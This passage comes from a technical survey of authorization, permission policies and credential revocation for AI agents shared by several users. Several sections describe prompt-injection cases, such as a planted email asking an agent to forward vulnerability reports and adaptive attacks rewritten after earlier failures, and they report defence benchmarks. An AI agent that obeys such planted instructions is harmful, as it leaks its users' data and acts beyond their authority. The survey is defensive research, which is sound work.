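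Many agents ask whoever is using them for permission instead of asking the authorization server. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) observes that in coding agents, anyone allowed to answer a prompt is implicitly allowed to change the policy. It contrasts this with Kubernetes, a system for running software in data centres, which lets users create a role only with permissions they already hold. If the shared agent asked for permission in the channel and Cara clicked "always allow", she would change the policy for everyone, even though she cannot read the budget herself.

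Kasselman and colleagues say in their July 2026 draft that a click in the agent's own interface does not count as authorization until the authorization server has turned it into a grant. They recommend CIBA for this, but concede that it doesn't suit approvals in the middle of a task well and that the IETF may need to design something more. They leave out of scope how an agent translates a task in ordinary language into a list of permissions. Flanagan reports that the IETF's OAuth group held a series of meetings from September 2026 on whether OAuth's assumptions still hold as authorization becomes more dynamic, and cautions that discussing a proposal does not mean adopting it.

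### Deriving limits and enforcing them

A narrow token protects the budget service, but the agent may have dozens of other tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the agent frameworks it audited control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, authorise each call. As a result, an agent with a mail tool can write to anyone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that limits should also cover whether the current step needs the tool, the details of the call (such as the recipient or the amount), how much data the call returns and what a subagent receives.

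Writing such limits by hand for every task is impractical, so several systems derive them. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, which uses a language model to write a policy for each task. The model receives the user's request and information the developer has chosen to trust, such as email addresses and file names, but not the text of emails, which an attacker could have written. Ordinary software then checks every action against the policy. For the request "respond to any urgent work emails", the policy allowed the agent to send mail only from the user's account, to addresses at her company and with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbade deleting anything.

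Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes, and an average of 12.2 under one that forbade only deletion. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. With Conseca, it forwarded them only when the user had told it to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

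The quality of Conseca's policies depends on how accurately the model infers what the user wants. The model is not given untrusted text, so it cannot predict actions that depend on that text. It could write a good policy for "summarise the minutes", but not reliably for "do whatever the minutes assign to us".

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change during the task. Their system checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A logic solver then compares the calls allowed by the old policy P and the proposed policy P′. If

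Calls(P′) ⊆ Calls(P),

the change takes effect immediately. Anything else needs approval. This is the subset rule of attenuation, applied to one agent over time. When the shared agent learns which channel the plan is for, for example, the system can restrict its messages to that channel without asking anyone. If the agent then reads a planted instruction to email the plan elsewhere, the model may fall for it and propose a new rule, but the solver will classify the rule as an expansion.

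On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks in which attackers plant instructions, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent while maintaining task completion. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of permissions to simulate a careless user, so most of the protection came from the rules that the model wrote. When people reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

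*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent independently and found that it reduced task completion by up to 7 percentage points. *AutoDojo* also used attacks that another model rewrote after seeing which attempts succeeded. Against an agent using GPT-4o mini, these attacks succeeded in 7.7 percent of cases with Progent and 52.4 percent with no defence.

A check on tool calls cannot determine where an argument came from. The agent may be allowed to email the depot manager, but the message could include a price from the budget or a sentence that an attacker wrote. Data-flow tracking attaches labels like those of Myers and Liskov to data, and can also mark data as untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes Fides, a system in which the planning model receives a placeholder instead of untrusted text. A separate model without tools can process the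 text behind the placeholder. If untrusted text has influenced the planning model, Fides blocks consequential actions such as payments.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded against Fides with its policies on. Turning on the policies reduced Fides's own task completion by 4.5 to about 16 percentage points, depending on the type of task. Compared with the ordinary agent, Fides's completion rate was 16 points lower on office tasks and 46 points lower on banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, completion of travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 percent because o1 used the placeholders better.

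Fides can also let the planning model see a yes-or-no answer extracted from untrusted text, on the grounds that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, the question is whether a draft has approval for release outside the company, and a false "yes" is enough to send out confidential data. The system still has to check whether the source of the answer has the right to approve a release.

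*SPA* (2026) presents a system that makes its plan before it reads untrusted material. With this measure alone, 4 of 949 attempted attacks succeeded. Adding data-flow tracking stopped those four but reduced task completion from 53 to 29 percent. About half of all runs ended because the agent tried to pass the result of one tool to another that required more trustworthy input.

| System | What it limits | Successful attacks, without and with it | Tasks completed, without and with it |
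|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | Actions, by a policy written for the task | No rate measured | 14.0 and 12.0 of 20 |
| Progent (GPT-4o) | Tool calls and their arguments | 39.9% and 1.0% | About the same |
| Fides (GPT-4o) | The flow of data into actions | 152 and 0 | Office 75% and 59%; banking 99% and 53% |
| Data-flow tracking in SPA | The flow of data into actions | 4 and 0 of 949 | 53% and 29% |

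AgentDojo results now make a weaker case for these defences because leading models resist the benchmark's standard attacks without help. *APPA* (2026) leaves AgentDojo out of its tests for this reason. *aiAuthZ* (2026) found an attack success rate of zero for two current models on banking tasks, so a strict list of permitted payees could not lower it. The list also cut task completion from 100 to 80 percent by blocking a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Other attacks still work, and in APPA's own tests they succeeded 30 to 40 percent of the time against control versions of two systems. A company should therefore not expect Progent's drop in attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with a current model, but it can't rely on the model alone.

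These measurements also come from agents with one user. They show how often an outsider took control of the agent, but not how often the agent used Ana's permissions to carry out Cara's request.

### A custodian for the credentials

These checks are useless if the agent can bypass them. If the agent program holds Ana's access token, an attacker who takes over the program can call the budget service directly. Zhu and colleagues therefore give the credentials to a custodian, a separate program between the agent and the services. The agent submits its planned calls, and the custodian works out which scopes they need and asks the user for any that are missing. The agent receives only a session token, which the services don't accept. For each permitted call, the custodian attaches the real credential and forwards the request.

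In tests with synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, the separation added at most 7 percent to the running time. Calculating the minimum scopes was also more reliable than asking a language model for them. Commercial models found the smallest set in 70 to 83 percent of cases, and open models did so in 20 to 34 percent.

MiniScope can restrict an agent only as finely as the services' scopes allow. If the user has allowed the agent to send mail, a planted instruction can still change the recipient. A custodian could prevent this by checking the operation itself. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, in which the user approves a standard description of one operation and the custodian carries out only an operation that matches it. For a shared agent, the custodian would also need to identify whom each call is for, because it may hold credentials for Ana, Ben and the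 company at once.

### Between the check and the effect

An action can be permitted when the system checks it but forbidden by the time it takes effect. Ana might approve sending "the current draft" to the supplier, and Ben might add notes on the code before the agent sends it. The software could avoid this by recording which version Ana approved. ZTAC, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, identifies the actual object before deciding whether to allow an operation, then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same object.

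Restrictions can also be lost when the system turns a policy into a credential. Suppose Ana permits the agent to send the summary to the depot manager, but the system issues a credential that permits sending mail to anyone. The mail service will check the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to any recipient. Zhou and Zhang's general rule is that the credentials and checks must allow only effects that the approved policy allows. A tool can break this rule without any change to its name or arguments, for example if it starts forwarding data to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang therefore propose that each tool come with a description of its possible effects, which its developer must keep up to date.

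Timing matters even more when agents work in parallel. Suppose the company permits one order of brackets and the shared agent gives the job to two subagents. If both check for an existing order before either places one, both will find none and order the brackets. To prevent this, the system has to check the limit and reserve the order in a single indivisible step. Zhou and Zhang note that part of the guarantee in *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tracks an agent's budgets and past actions, depends on the system considering one action at a time.

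A lost reply is harder to deal with. If the supplier's server stops responding after a subagent places an order, the order may or may not have gone through. Ordinary software repeats the request with the same identifier so that the server can recognise a duplicate. An agent may instead split the order in two or use a different tool, and then the identifiers no longer match. Until the supplier confirms what happened, the company should treat the brackets as already bought.

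### When people stop reading the requests

Asking a person catches some of these mistakes, but only if the person reads the question. Frequent prompts make people less likely to read them, a problem known as consent fatigue. Zhu and colleagues describe when products asked for approval in late 2025. Claude asked about every call to a custom tool server, OpenAI's Codex asked only about high-risk actions such as network access, and users were asked about connections to services such as Gmail once, at the start.

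In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation in 18 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the type of user. If these are shares of a user's requests, somebody who makes 20 requests a day would see about 4 to 12 prompts. In a shared channel, the prompts would not be spread evenly, because Ana would have to answer whenever anybody's request involved the budget. In Progent, only 6 percent of policy changes were expansions that needed approval, but we can't work out the number of prompts per day from a share of policy changes.

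Research on approvals tends to assume an approver who makes no mistakes. *SPIDES* (2026), for example, measures how many tasks a browser agent completes as the limit on approvals rises, using a simulated user who always distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones. This test shows how much an agent could gain from correct answers, but not how accurately a tired person would answer.

One remedy is to approve a plan instead of each step. Conseca can show the user its policy, with a reason for each rule, before the agent starts. Zhou and Zhang suggest approving a limited exploration first, then the resulting plan, and reusing an approval as long as its conditions still hold. Exploration comes first because a plan made before the agent reads the minutes cannot include what they reveal. Plans can also be too vague to carry out. When SPA first wrote its plans in abstract terms, most failures came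 from matching the steps to actual tools, and it completed no travel tasks.

Payments have a more formal version of advance approval. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as published in September 2025, a user signs a mandate with a cryptographic key. If she is present when the agent makes the purchase, she signs the exact purchase. If she won't be present, she can sign conditions in advance, such as "these parts from this supplier, up to €5,000, before Friday". The supplier and the payment company can check her signature without interrupting her.

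Such a mandate is good evidence of what Ana agreed to, unlike a click in a chat window. But her signature does not show that Ben accepts the parts, and if the company requires both approvals, somebody still has to check for both. A mandate also needs a record of what the agent has already spent, because two €4,000 orders would each fall within a €5,000 limit.

Risk-based approval limits prompts to serious actions. Progent, for example, lets users automatically approve permission expansions for tools that read only trusted local data, while requiring confirmation for the rest. A fixed list of risky tools works poorly for a shared agent because the risk depends on the audience, so reading the salaries is harmless in Ana's private chat but serious in the channel. A better rule would require approval from whoever is responsible for the data or the money when an action adds a recipient, spends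 money or cannot be undone.

### Whether a permission can ever leak

Because permissions can change in so many ways, the company might want software that checks in advance whether its rules could ever let Cara obtain the salaries. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no algorithm can answer this kind of question for every system.

One model represents permissions as a table with a row for each person or program and a column for each resource. Each cell lists that person's or program's rights over that resource. Commands change the table when certain conditions hold, for example "if Ana controls the budget, she may give the agent the right to read it". A system is unsafe if some sequence of commands can put a right in a cell where it does not belong.

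The proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer program. Rows stand for cells of the computer's memory, rights stand for the symbols in them, and each command carries out one step of the program. The designer can arrange for a right to leak exactly when the program reaches a chosen final state. A general method for detecting leaks would therefore determine whether any given program ever reaches that state, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

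The imitation behind this result needs an unlimited supply of new rows, which creating subagents provides. If a company fixes the list of people, agents and resources, the number of possible tables is finite, and a computer can still, in principle, analyse the company's rules by searching every table. With Ana, Ben, Cara, the shared agent, five resources and a single right to read, there are 2²⁰ tables, or about a million. Adding a second right, to change permissions, raises this to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

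The question also becomes decidable if each command makes only one change to the table, though it can still take very long to answer. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found and corrected an error in the original proof for this case, which assumed that such systems could be analysed as if rights were only ever added.

In *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) studied a modern standard in which a user can reach a resource if a path of relationships connects them. They proved that, with one change per command and a fixed set of possible users and resources, deciding whether the system is safe from leaks is coNP-complete. A leak is easy to confirm once somebody has found the sequence of changes that causes it, but no known method can always show quickly that no such sequence exists. Their algorithm examines at most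 about 1.45ⁿ combinations for *n* possible connections, compared with 2ⁿ for a simple search. For 40 connections, that is about 3 million instead of a trillion. Giving people mutually exclusive roles, so that nobody can both prepare and authorise a payment, is a sensible security rule, but it brings the algorithm close to its worst case.

Some systems are much easier to analyse. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes one that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976. Their system allows rights to spread in only a few simple ways, so the time needed to check for leaks grows only in proportion to the system's size.

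A company can apply the same idea to its agents by restricting how their permissions may grow. Under Progent's rule, an agent's permissions can only shrink unless somebody approves an expansion, so the company only needs to check what each approver can approve. If the company also adopts the Kubernetes rule, under which people can pass on only permissions they hold themselves, Cara can never approve access to the salaries, but Ana still can, including by mistake.

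## Revoking credentials across systems

Cara's contract ends at noon on Wednesday, while the shared agent is still working on the delivery plan. The agent has a refresh token and an access token for her, the scheduling subagent has a token for the roadmap, and the supplier's authorization server has issued a token of its own. The company can disable Cara's account in seconds, but each credential keeps working until it expires or the service that checks it is informed of the decision. South calls revocation largely unsolved when agents pass authority along a chain.

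### Asking the authorization server

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the basic OAuth procedure. The client authenticates itself to the authorization server and sends the token it wants revoked. The server confirms that it issued the token to that client, then invalidates it. The standard recommends, but doesn't require, that servers be able to revoke access tokens. A server that can do so should, when it revokes a refresh token, also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same grant. If the server replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the client must assume that the token still works.

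This procedure suits a user who logs out or uninstalls an application. It is less useful when the client is the problem, since an agent under an attacker's control won't ask to have its own tokens revoked. An administrator can end Cara's grants directly at the authorization server, but the standard leaves the method to each product. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a common request that a security tool or an outside login service could send to make an authorization server revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login. The February version of this individual draft was set to expire on 29 August 2026.

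The file service still has to find out that a token has been revoked. Some access tokens are only references to a record at the authorization server, so the file service has to look them up. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised this lookup. The file service sends the token, and the server returns either `active: true` with details such as the user and scope, or `active: false`. The server should not explain why a token is inactive, so the file service can't tell whether Cara has left or her token has expired. Services may cache the answers to reduce the load, but one that caches for a minute may accept a revoked token for up to a minute. Richer suggests that highly sensitive services turn caching off.

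Other access tokens, like the subagent's token for the roadmap, are self-contained. The file service checks the token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server. This is fast and works even when that server is down, but revoking the token doesn't change it, so the file service keeps accepting it until it expires. Lodderstedt and colleagues noted that immediate revocation would need extra communication between the two systems, which had not been standardized at the time.

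### How long a revoked token stays usable

Suppose a self-contained token lasts *T* seconds, the agent makes *r* calls a second, and the revocation comes at a random moment in the token's life. The time left is then anywhere between 0 and *T* with equal probability, so it averages *T*/2. The expected number of calls after the revocation is

E = *rT*/2.

If an access token keeps working until it expires, an agent making two calls a second can make an average of 3,600 more calls after revocation with a one-hour token, or 300 with a five-minute token. The worst case is twice as many.

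Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. This holds for the file service, where access ends when the token expires. Only the authorization server must still be notified of the revocation, so that it refuses the agent's next token request. Short lifetimes also make leaked copies less dangerous. NIST warns that keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs, but a five-minute token found in last week's log has already expired.

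The price is more work for the authorization server. If *N* agents each renew their token every *T* seconds, the server receives L = *N*/*T* requests a second. Multiplying exposure by load gives

E × L = (*rT*/2) × (*N*/*T*) = *rN*/2,

in which *T* has cancelled out. Halving the exposure therefore always doubles the load. For 1,000 agents that each make two calls a second to one service:

| How the service checks | Average calls after revocation | Requests per second to the authorization server |
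|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token, 1 hour | 3,600 | 0.3 |
| Self-contained token, 5 minutes | 300 | 3.3 |
| Self-contained token, 30 seconds | 30 | 33 |
| Introspection, cached for 30 seconds | 30 | 33 |
| Introspection on every call | About 0 | 2,000 |

Shortening token lifetimes from an hour to five minutes adds three requests a second for a thousand agents, so load is a weak reason to keep one-hour tokens. Very short lifetimes, however, make agents vulnerable to outages, because every agent with a 30-second token stops within 30 seconds if the authorization server fails.

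The number of calls is also a poor measure of harm, since a single call can export the salaries file. Five-minute tokens seem sensible for ordinary reading, with token introspection on every call for payments, deletions and the most sensitive files.

Delegation can lengthen the exposure. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that revoking a token does not by itself deal with credentials derived from it. Suppose the supplier's server gave the supplier's agent a one-hour token before noon and never hears that the company has withdrawn its authority. Just before that token expires, the agent exchanges it for a new one-hour token for a subagent, which later does the same for another. The first token has *T*/2 left on average, and each late exchange adds almost *T*. After *n* exchanges, the exposure is close to

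*T*/2 + *nT*.

With one-hour tokens and three exchanges, an agent can keep acting for about three and a half hours after the revocation, long enough to make 25,200 calls at two per second.

The supplier's server can prevent this by never letting a token outlive its parent:

expiry(child) ≤ expiry(parent).

Every token in the chain then expires no later than the first one, so the average exposure returns to at most *T*/2, however long the chain is. The server has to apply the same limit to refresh tokens, or a subagent could keep renewing its access after its parent's authority ends.

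The cap complicates long tasks. A subagent that starts 55 minutes into its parent's one-hour token gets a five-minute token, and if it needs longer, the parent must renew first and pass the new authority down. With five-minute tokens, a thousand chains of four agents would send the authorization servers about 13 requests a second. But each renewal starts at the top of the chain, where the company's decision takes effect.

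### Sending the news to other services

Waiting for tokens to expire is slow, and many services also keep their own login sessions, which may last for days. The Shared Signals Framework lets one system notify another of a change as it happens. The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced on 16 September 2025 that it had approved the framework and two companion specifications as final.

*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how a transmitter sends signed events to a receiver over an agreed stream. The transmitter is often a company's login service, and the receiver an application that relies on it. An event can concern a user, device, session, application, group or single token.

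Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define the events about access. A `session-revoked` event reports that a session has ended, `token-claims-change` reports a new value for something in a token, such as the user's role, and `credential-change` reports that somebody has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential. When Cara leaves, the exchange might go like this:

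1. The company's login service disables her account, and its authorization server stops renewing her tokens.
2. The login service signs a `session-revoked` event that identifies Cara and queues it on every stream that covers her.
3. It pushes the event to the file service's address, or the file service collects it the next time it polls.
4. The file service verifies the signature, finds the sessions and tokens that match, and stops accepting them.

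The framework doesn't guarantee step 4. Each deployment can decide whether receivers must enforce an event or may treat it only as information, and the IETF standard for the event format describes events as statements of fact, not commands. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is stricter about agents. It doesn't require anyone to subscribe to the events, but anyone who receives a revocation must enforce it without undue delay and stop using cached decisions that depend on it.

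The file service also has to connect the event to the right tokens. If the shared agent read the roadmap under its own account, an event about Cara won't match any token there. An event about the agent would match, but it would also end the agent's access on behalf of Ana and Ben.

### When the news doesn't arrive

A receiver that is offline or doesn't poll regularly may miss events permanently. The OpenID Foundation's *Flow control* (April 2025), a working-group discussion, notes that a transmitter may store any number of events and may start dropping them when a receiver is down.

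Either side can also pause a stream, and working-group participants have disagreed about what this does. In the OpenID Foundation's *Behaviour of Polling Endpoint When Paused or Disabled* (2025), one wrote that the status determines whether the transmitter can add new events, and proposed that polling a paused stream return an empty list. In the foundation's *Make event queueing explicit* (2025), a participant wrote that a paused stream still queues events and only delays sending them. A reply added that there is a practical limit to how many events a transmitter can hold. A receiver therefore shouldn't take an empty list to mean that nobody has lost access unless it knows the stream is running.

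Two of the framework's settings can also cause a receiver to miss a revocation. A transmitter may start new streams with no subjects, so the file service receives no events about Cara until it adds her. A transmitter may also mark part of an event's subject as critical, and a receiver that can't process that part must discard the whole event. Discarding the event prevents the receiver from misapplying it, but leaves the old access in place.

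After an outage, it is safest for the file service to ignore its cached decisions and check every active token again. If it doesn't, short token lifetimes limit how long a revoked token keeps working. A company needs short lifetimes as well as revocation events, because events revoke access quickly only when everything works.

The September 2025 draft *OpenID Provider Commands 1.0* (Hardt and McGuinness, 2025) takes a more direct approach by letting a login service instruct an application to change a user's account. An application that receives an `invalidate` command for Cara must revoke all her sessions and tokens, including long-lasting access she has granted to other software. The application replies with the state of the account, so the login service can check whether the command worked. If the application is offline, the login service has to try again with a new command, because the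 draft recommends that each one expire within two minutes.

An `invalidate` command would cut off an agent that Cara had connected to her account. It would also cut off every other program she had connected, because the command identifies her account and has no field for a particular agent. Applications don't have to support any of the account commands, and they reject commands from a login service they don't recognise.

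Neither system reaches a service that has no relationship with the sender, so the company can't use them to revoke access at the supplier unless the supplier has agreed to accept its events or commands. Without that agreement, the company can still refuse to issue new grants and ask the supplier to limit how long its tokens last. For anything else, it has to phone the supplier.

There seem to be no published measurements of how long a revocation takes to reach every service an agent uses. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's event format could help, since an event can record both when the revocation happened and when the transmitter issued the event. The two times are 168 seconds apart in their sample, but the values are illustrative. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that some of an authorization server's own machines may receive notice of a revocation later than others, but give no figure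 for the delay. Zhu and Wang tested revocation in 17 scenarios, but without real service providers. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (July 2026) sets minimum features for products that exchange these events, which should at least make such measurements easier to compare.

### Old permissions and new documents

A service can receive every revocation and still make the wrong decision if it checks an old copy of the permissions. Google's 2019 paper on Zanzibar, its system for storing permissions on servers around the world, describes this danger.

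Suppose an administrator removes Cara from the plan's folder, and Ana then adds a list of planned redundancies. If Cara's next request reaches a server that hasn't yet received the change, the server still counts her as a member and shows her the list. Google's engineers called this the "new enemy" problem, because the person who must not see the document was allowed to read it until a moment ago.

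A few seconds' delay would do little harm if Cara could only reread what she could read that morning, but it is harmful when old permissions are applied to new content. Zanzibar prevents this by issuing a marker that records a point in time. When Ana saves the list, the document service obtains a marker and stores it with that version. The service sends the marker with every request to open the list, and Zanzibar must then use permissions at least as recent as the marker. The administrator removed Cara before Ana saved the list, so the check reflects her removal. For older documents, Zanzibar can use a nearby copy of the permissions that is slightly out of date, which is faster.

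Agents can bring the problem back because many of them search an index of the company's documents. If the index keeps its own copy of each document's permissions, a search may never check permissions in Zanzibar.

### Tokens narrowed offline and limits on use

Tokens that a holder has narrowed offline, such as macaroons with added caveats, are the hardest to revoke because the issuer doesn't know whom to notify. South finds no clear, immediate way to pass a revocation down a chain of such tokens.

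How serious this is depends on who checks the token. The company's file service checks its own macaroons, and every macaroon derived from `plan-17` still contains that identifier. If the file service refuses the identifier, it disables all of them at once, wherever they are, including those the company's own subagents are using. The file service may not know enough about the supplier's copy to refuse only that one.

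Biscuits are harder to revoke because any service with the issuer's public key can check and accept them without contacting the company. The company would have to tell each of those services to reject the token, and they may have no way to receive that message.

South suggests limiting the number of times an agent can use a credential, since a fast agent can take many actions before a time limit expires. A token limited to 50 calls allows at most 50 after it is revoked, however long the revocation takes to reach other systems. If the revocation comes at a random point in the token's use, about 25 calls remain on average.

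A signed token can't count its own uses, so the service that accepts it has to. If a token limited to 50 uses works at three services and each keeps its own count, the token can be used 150 times. A shared counter fixes this, but the service must then contact the counter on every call. It could as easily check whether the token is still valid. Use limits therefore help most when one service keeps the count and may lose contact with the issuer. They also suit rare and serious actions, such as placing one order. They work less well for reading files, because nobody knows in advance how many files an agent will need, and failed calls may use up the allowance.

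### Removing an agent everywhere

Withdrawing Cara's credentials leaves the shared agent in place, as it should. The company will eventually retire the agent, or have to remove it quickly after an attack. Revoking its tokens won't be enough, because it can prove its identity again and request new ones. South warns that a compromised agent whose credentials have been revoked may keep its registrations and trust relationships, which makes it a dormant threat.

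Ending access is different from removing an identity. Hardt and McGuinness's four commands for user accounts all end the account's sessions and revoke its tokens, but they leave the account in different states.

| Command | State of the account afterwards |
|---|---|
| Invalidate | Active, so the user can log in again |
| Suspend | Temporarily unavailable |
| Archive | Removed from the application's register, but the login service can restore it |
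| Delete | Gone, along with all its data |

After a suspected attack, archiving is usually the better first step, because deletion may destroy the evidence.

An agent's identity is spread across several systems. South recommends that a company end the identity in its central login service, invalidate every credential and delete the agent's SCIM record. The login service should then notify other organisations of the removal through the Shared Signals Framework, so they can remove the agent from their access lists. The company also has to reassign or shut down whatever the agent owns.

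The company should first stop issuing credentials for the agent's identifier. Otherwise, a supplier that admits new agents automatically, as Carleton proposes, could delete the shared agent and accept it again a minute later as a new one.

The standard `credential-change` event has a value for X.509 certificates, which it can identify by issuer and serial number, but none for workload identity tokens. The company and the supplier would have to agree privately on a value before announcing that a token has been revoked.

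A new agent can also gain access that nobody decided to grant it. Suppose the supplier never removes `spiffe://company.example/agents/planning-channel` from its access list, and a year later the company gives that name to a different agent. The new agent inherits the old one's access. The company can prevent this by never reusing a name.

To find leftover accounts, the company's login service can send an application a Provider Command requesting a list of the accounts it still holds for the company, including when each was last used if the application records it. Applications don't have to support this command either. The company can send it only to applications it knows about, so the search may miss accounts that an agent created when it registered itself with new services during its tasks.

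## Withdrawing one principal's authority from shared work

On Wednesday morning the shared agent is booking delivery slots with the supplier. Cara and Ben have each authorised the bookings, though either approval alone would have been enough under the company's rules. The agent has passed the scheduling to a subagent, which has put a booking request in the supplier's queue. Cara's contract ends at noon, but Ben still works for the company and still wants the slots.

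The company could remove everything that followed from Cara's approval: the agent's session, the subagent and the queued request. But Ben's job also relies on them, so it would stop too. Or the company could leave the agent running, since Ben's approval is still valid. But then the agent may keep using a credential it obtained on Cara's authority, and the supplier may accept the queued request on Thursday because of an approval that ended on Wednesday.

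### Recursive revocation in databases

Database designers faced a similar choice in the 1970s. In 1976, Patricia Griffiths and Bradford Wade described the permission system of System R, an experimental IBM database whose users could pass rights over their tables to one another. Their rule was that revoking a grant should leave everyone's permissions as if nobody had ever made it. If users make the grants G₁, …, Gₙ and somebody then revokes Gᵢ, the result should be the same as after

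G₁, …, Gᵢ₋₁, Gᵢ₊₁, …, Gₙ.

To apply the rule, the database records the time of each grant. When it deletes a grant, it checks every grant the recipient made and keeps only those the recipient could have made using an earlier right from somebody else. It repeats this for everyone who loses a right, which is why the procedure is called recursive revocation. The recorded times stop two users from keeping a revoked right by granting it to each other.

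The rule can interrupt shared work that one principal still authorises. Suppose Cara authorised the agent at 9:00, the agent engaged the subagent at 9:30 and Ben authorised the agent at 10:00. When the company revokes Cara's grant, the agent keeps its authority through Ben's grant. The subagent loses its authority, because at 9:30 the agent had only Cara's grant to pass on. Ben's job stops partway through, although his grant would let the agent engage the same subagent again immediately.

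Åsa Hagström and colleagues showed in 2001 that recursive revocation is one of several reasonable kinds of revocation. They classified revocation along three dimensions with two options each, which gives eight kinds.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Propagation | *Local:* only the named holder loses the right. *Global:* anyone who depended on that holder for it loses it too. |
| Dominance | *Weak:* grants that the holder received from other people survive. *Strong:* the revoker also cancels those grants if the people who made them depend on the revoker. |
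| Resilience | *Deletion:* a later grant restores the right. *Negative permission:* a standing denial overrides other grants, including later ones. |

When Cara leaves, the company should revoke her authority with global propagation, so that a subagent working only for her loses its access, and with weak dominance, so that Ben's grant survives. Strong dominance would risk removing Ben's grant too, because his authority also comes from the company, which is doing the revoking. The company might reasonably put a standing denial on Cara's account in case somebody adds her back to a channel by mistake. A standing denial on the shared agent would also block Ben's work.

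### Removing one link from a delegation graph

*VERA*, an August 2026 proposal by Liu, Yu and Jiang, applies global propagation and weak dominance to agents. It represents delegations as a graph, with an arrow, or edge, from whoever delegates authority to the agent that receives it. Every path starts at a root, a source of authority that the services have agreed to trust. An agent is authorised as long as at least one unrevoked path leads from a root to it.

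Write reach(G) for the set of agents that such paths reach in the graph G. Revoking an edge *e* should remove authority from exactly

T(*e*, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without *e*).

Starting from the roots, the software follows every edge and lists the agents it reaches, then deletes *e* and repeats the search. Agents missing from the second list lose their authority, because every path to them used *e*. The running time is proportional to the number of agents and edges.

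Suppose Cara also engaged a translation agent, which uses another agent at an outside translation company. Cara and Ben are the roots, and the company revokes both of Cara's edges.

| Method | Agents that lose authority | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Remove everything downstream of Cara | Shared agent, subagent, translation agent, outside agent | Stops Ben's job |
| Remove everything downstream, within the company's own systems | Shared agent, subagent, translation agent | Stops Ben's job and misses the outside agent |
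| VERA | Translation agent, outside agent | None |

VERA ignores the order in which people made their grants, so the subagent from 9:30 keeps working for Ben. Circular grants cause no trouble either, since a loop that no root can reach gives nobody authority. But Zhu and Wang caution that the right result sometimes depends on the history of the grants, not just the current paths.

Calculating simultaneous revocations separately can leave an agent authorised by people who have all left. If Ben and Cara leave on the same day, the shared agent keeps its authority through Ben when only Cara's edge is revoked, and through Cara when only Ben's is. Software that calculates these two results separately and combines them will therefore leave the agent authorised. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on 39,991 sets of edges in random graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of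 cases. Software can avoid the error by deleting all the revoked edges before repeating the search, or by applying each revocation to a graph from which the earlier ones have already been removed.

An outside company may want to check the result itself, so VERA sends it a list of the agents that lose authority and a signed, unrevoked path for each agent that keeps it. Whoever runs an agent also signs a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted, which prevents the sender from hiding Ben's delegation to make the shared agent appear to have lost its authority. For a graph of 2,000 agents, calculating the result took about 2 milliseconds and checking the signed evidence took about 464. A service does this work once per revocation rather than on every call.

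In their main test, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent received authority from several others. Removing everything downstream gave the right result in 35.7 percent of 1,960 revocations, and removing it only within one organisation's systems did so in 49 percent. VERA was right every time, as expected, because the test uses VERA's own rule to define a right answer. The simpler methods' failure rates are more useful, although the researchers designed the workflows themselves.

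They also examined the code of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers. Of the 47 graphs they extracted, 31 contained an agent or step with several predecessors, so sharing seems common. However, these graphs show only which steps can follow which, not who delegated authority to whom.

VERA determines which agents keep their authority, but it does not replace the credential that the shared agent was using for Cara or recall the request in the supplier's queue. Its rule also works only when any one approval is enough. If the company had required both Ben and Cara to approve the bookings, VERA would still find a path from Ben and wrongly keep the agent authorised.

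### Effects that arrive after the stop

Cancelling the task may not stop the queued request. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an extension for long-running tasks, a server must acknowledge a cancellation request but need not stop the work, and the task may still finish normally. The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it has sent the request, and it then cannot find out whether the work stopped. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) notes that cancellation in the November 2025 version returned the state of the task. Since July 2026 it has returned only the acknowledgement.

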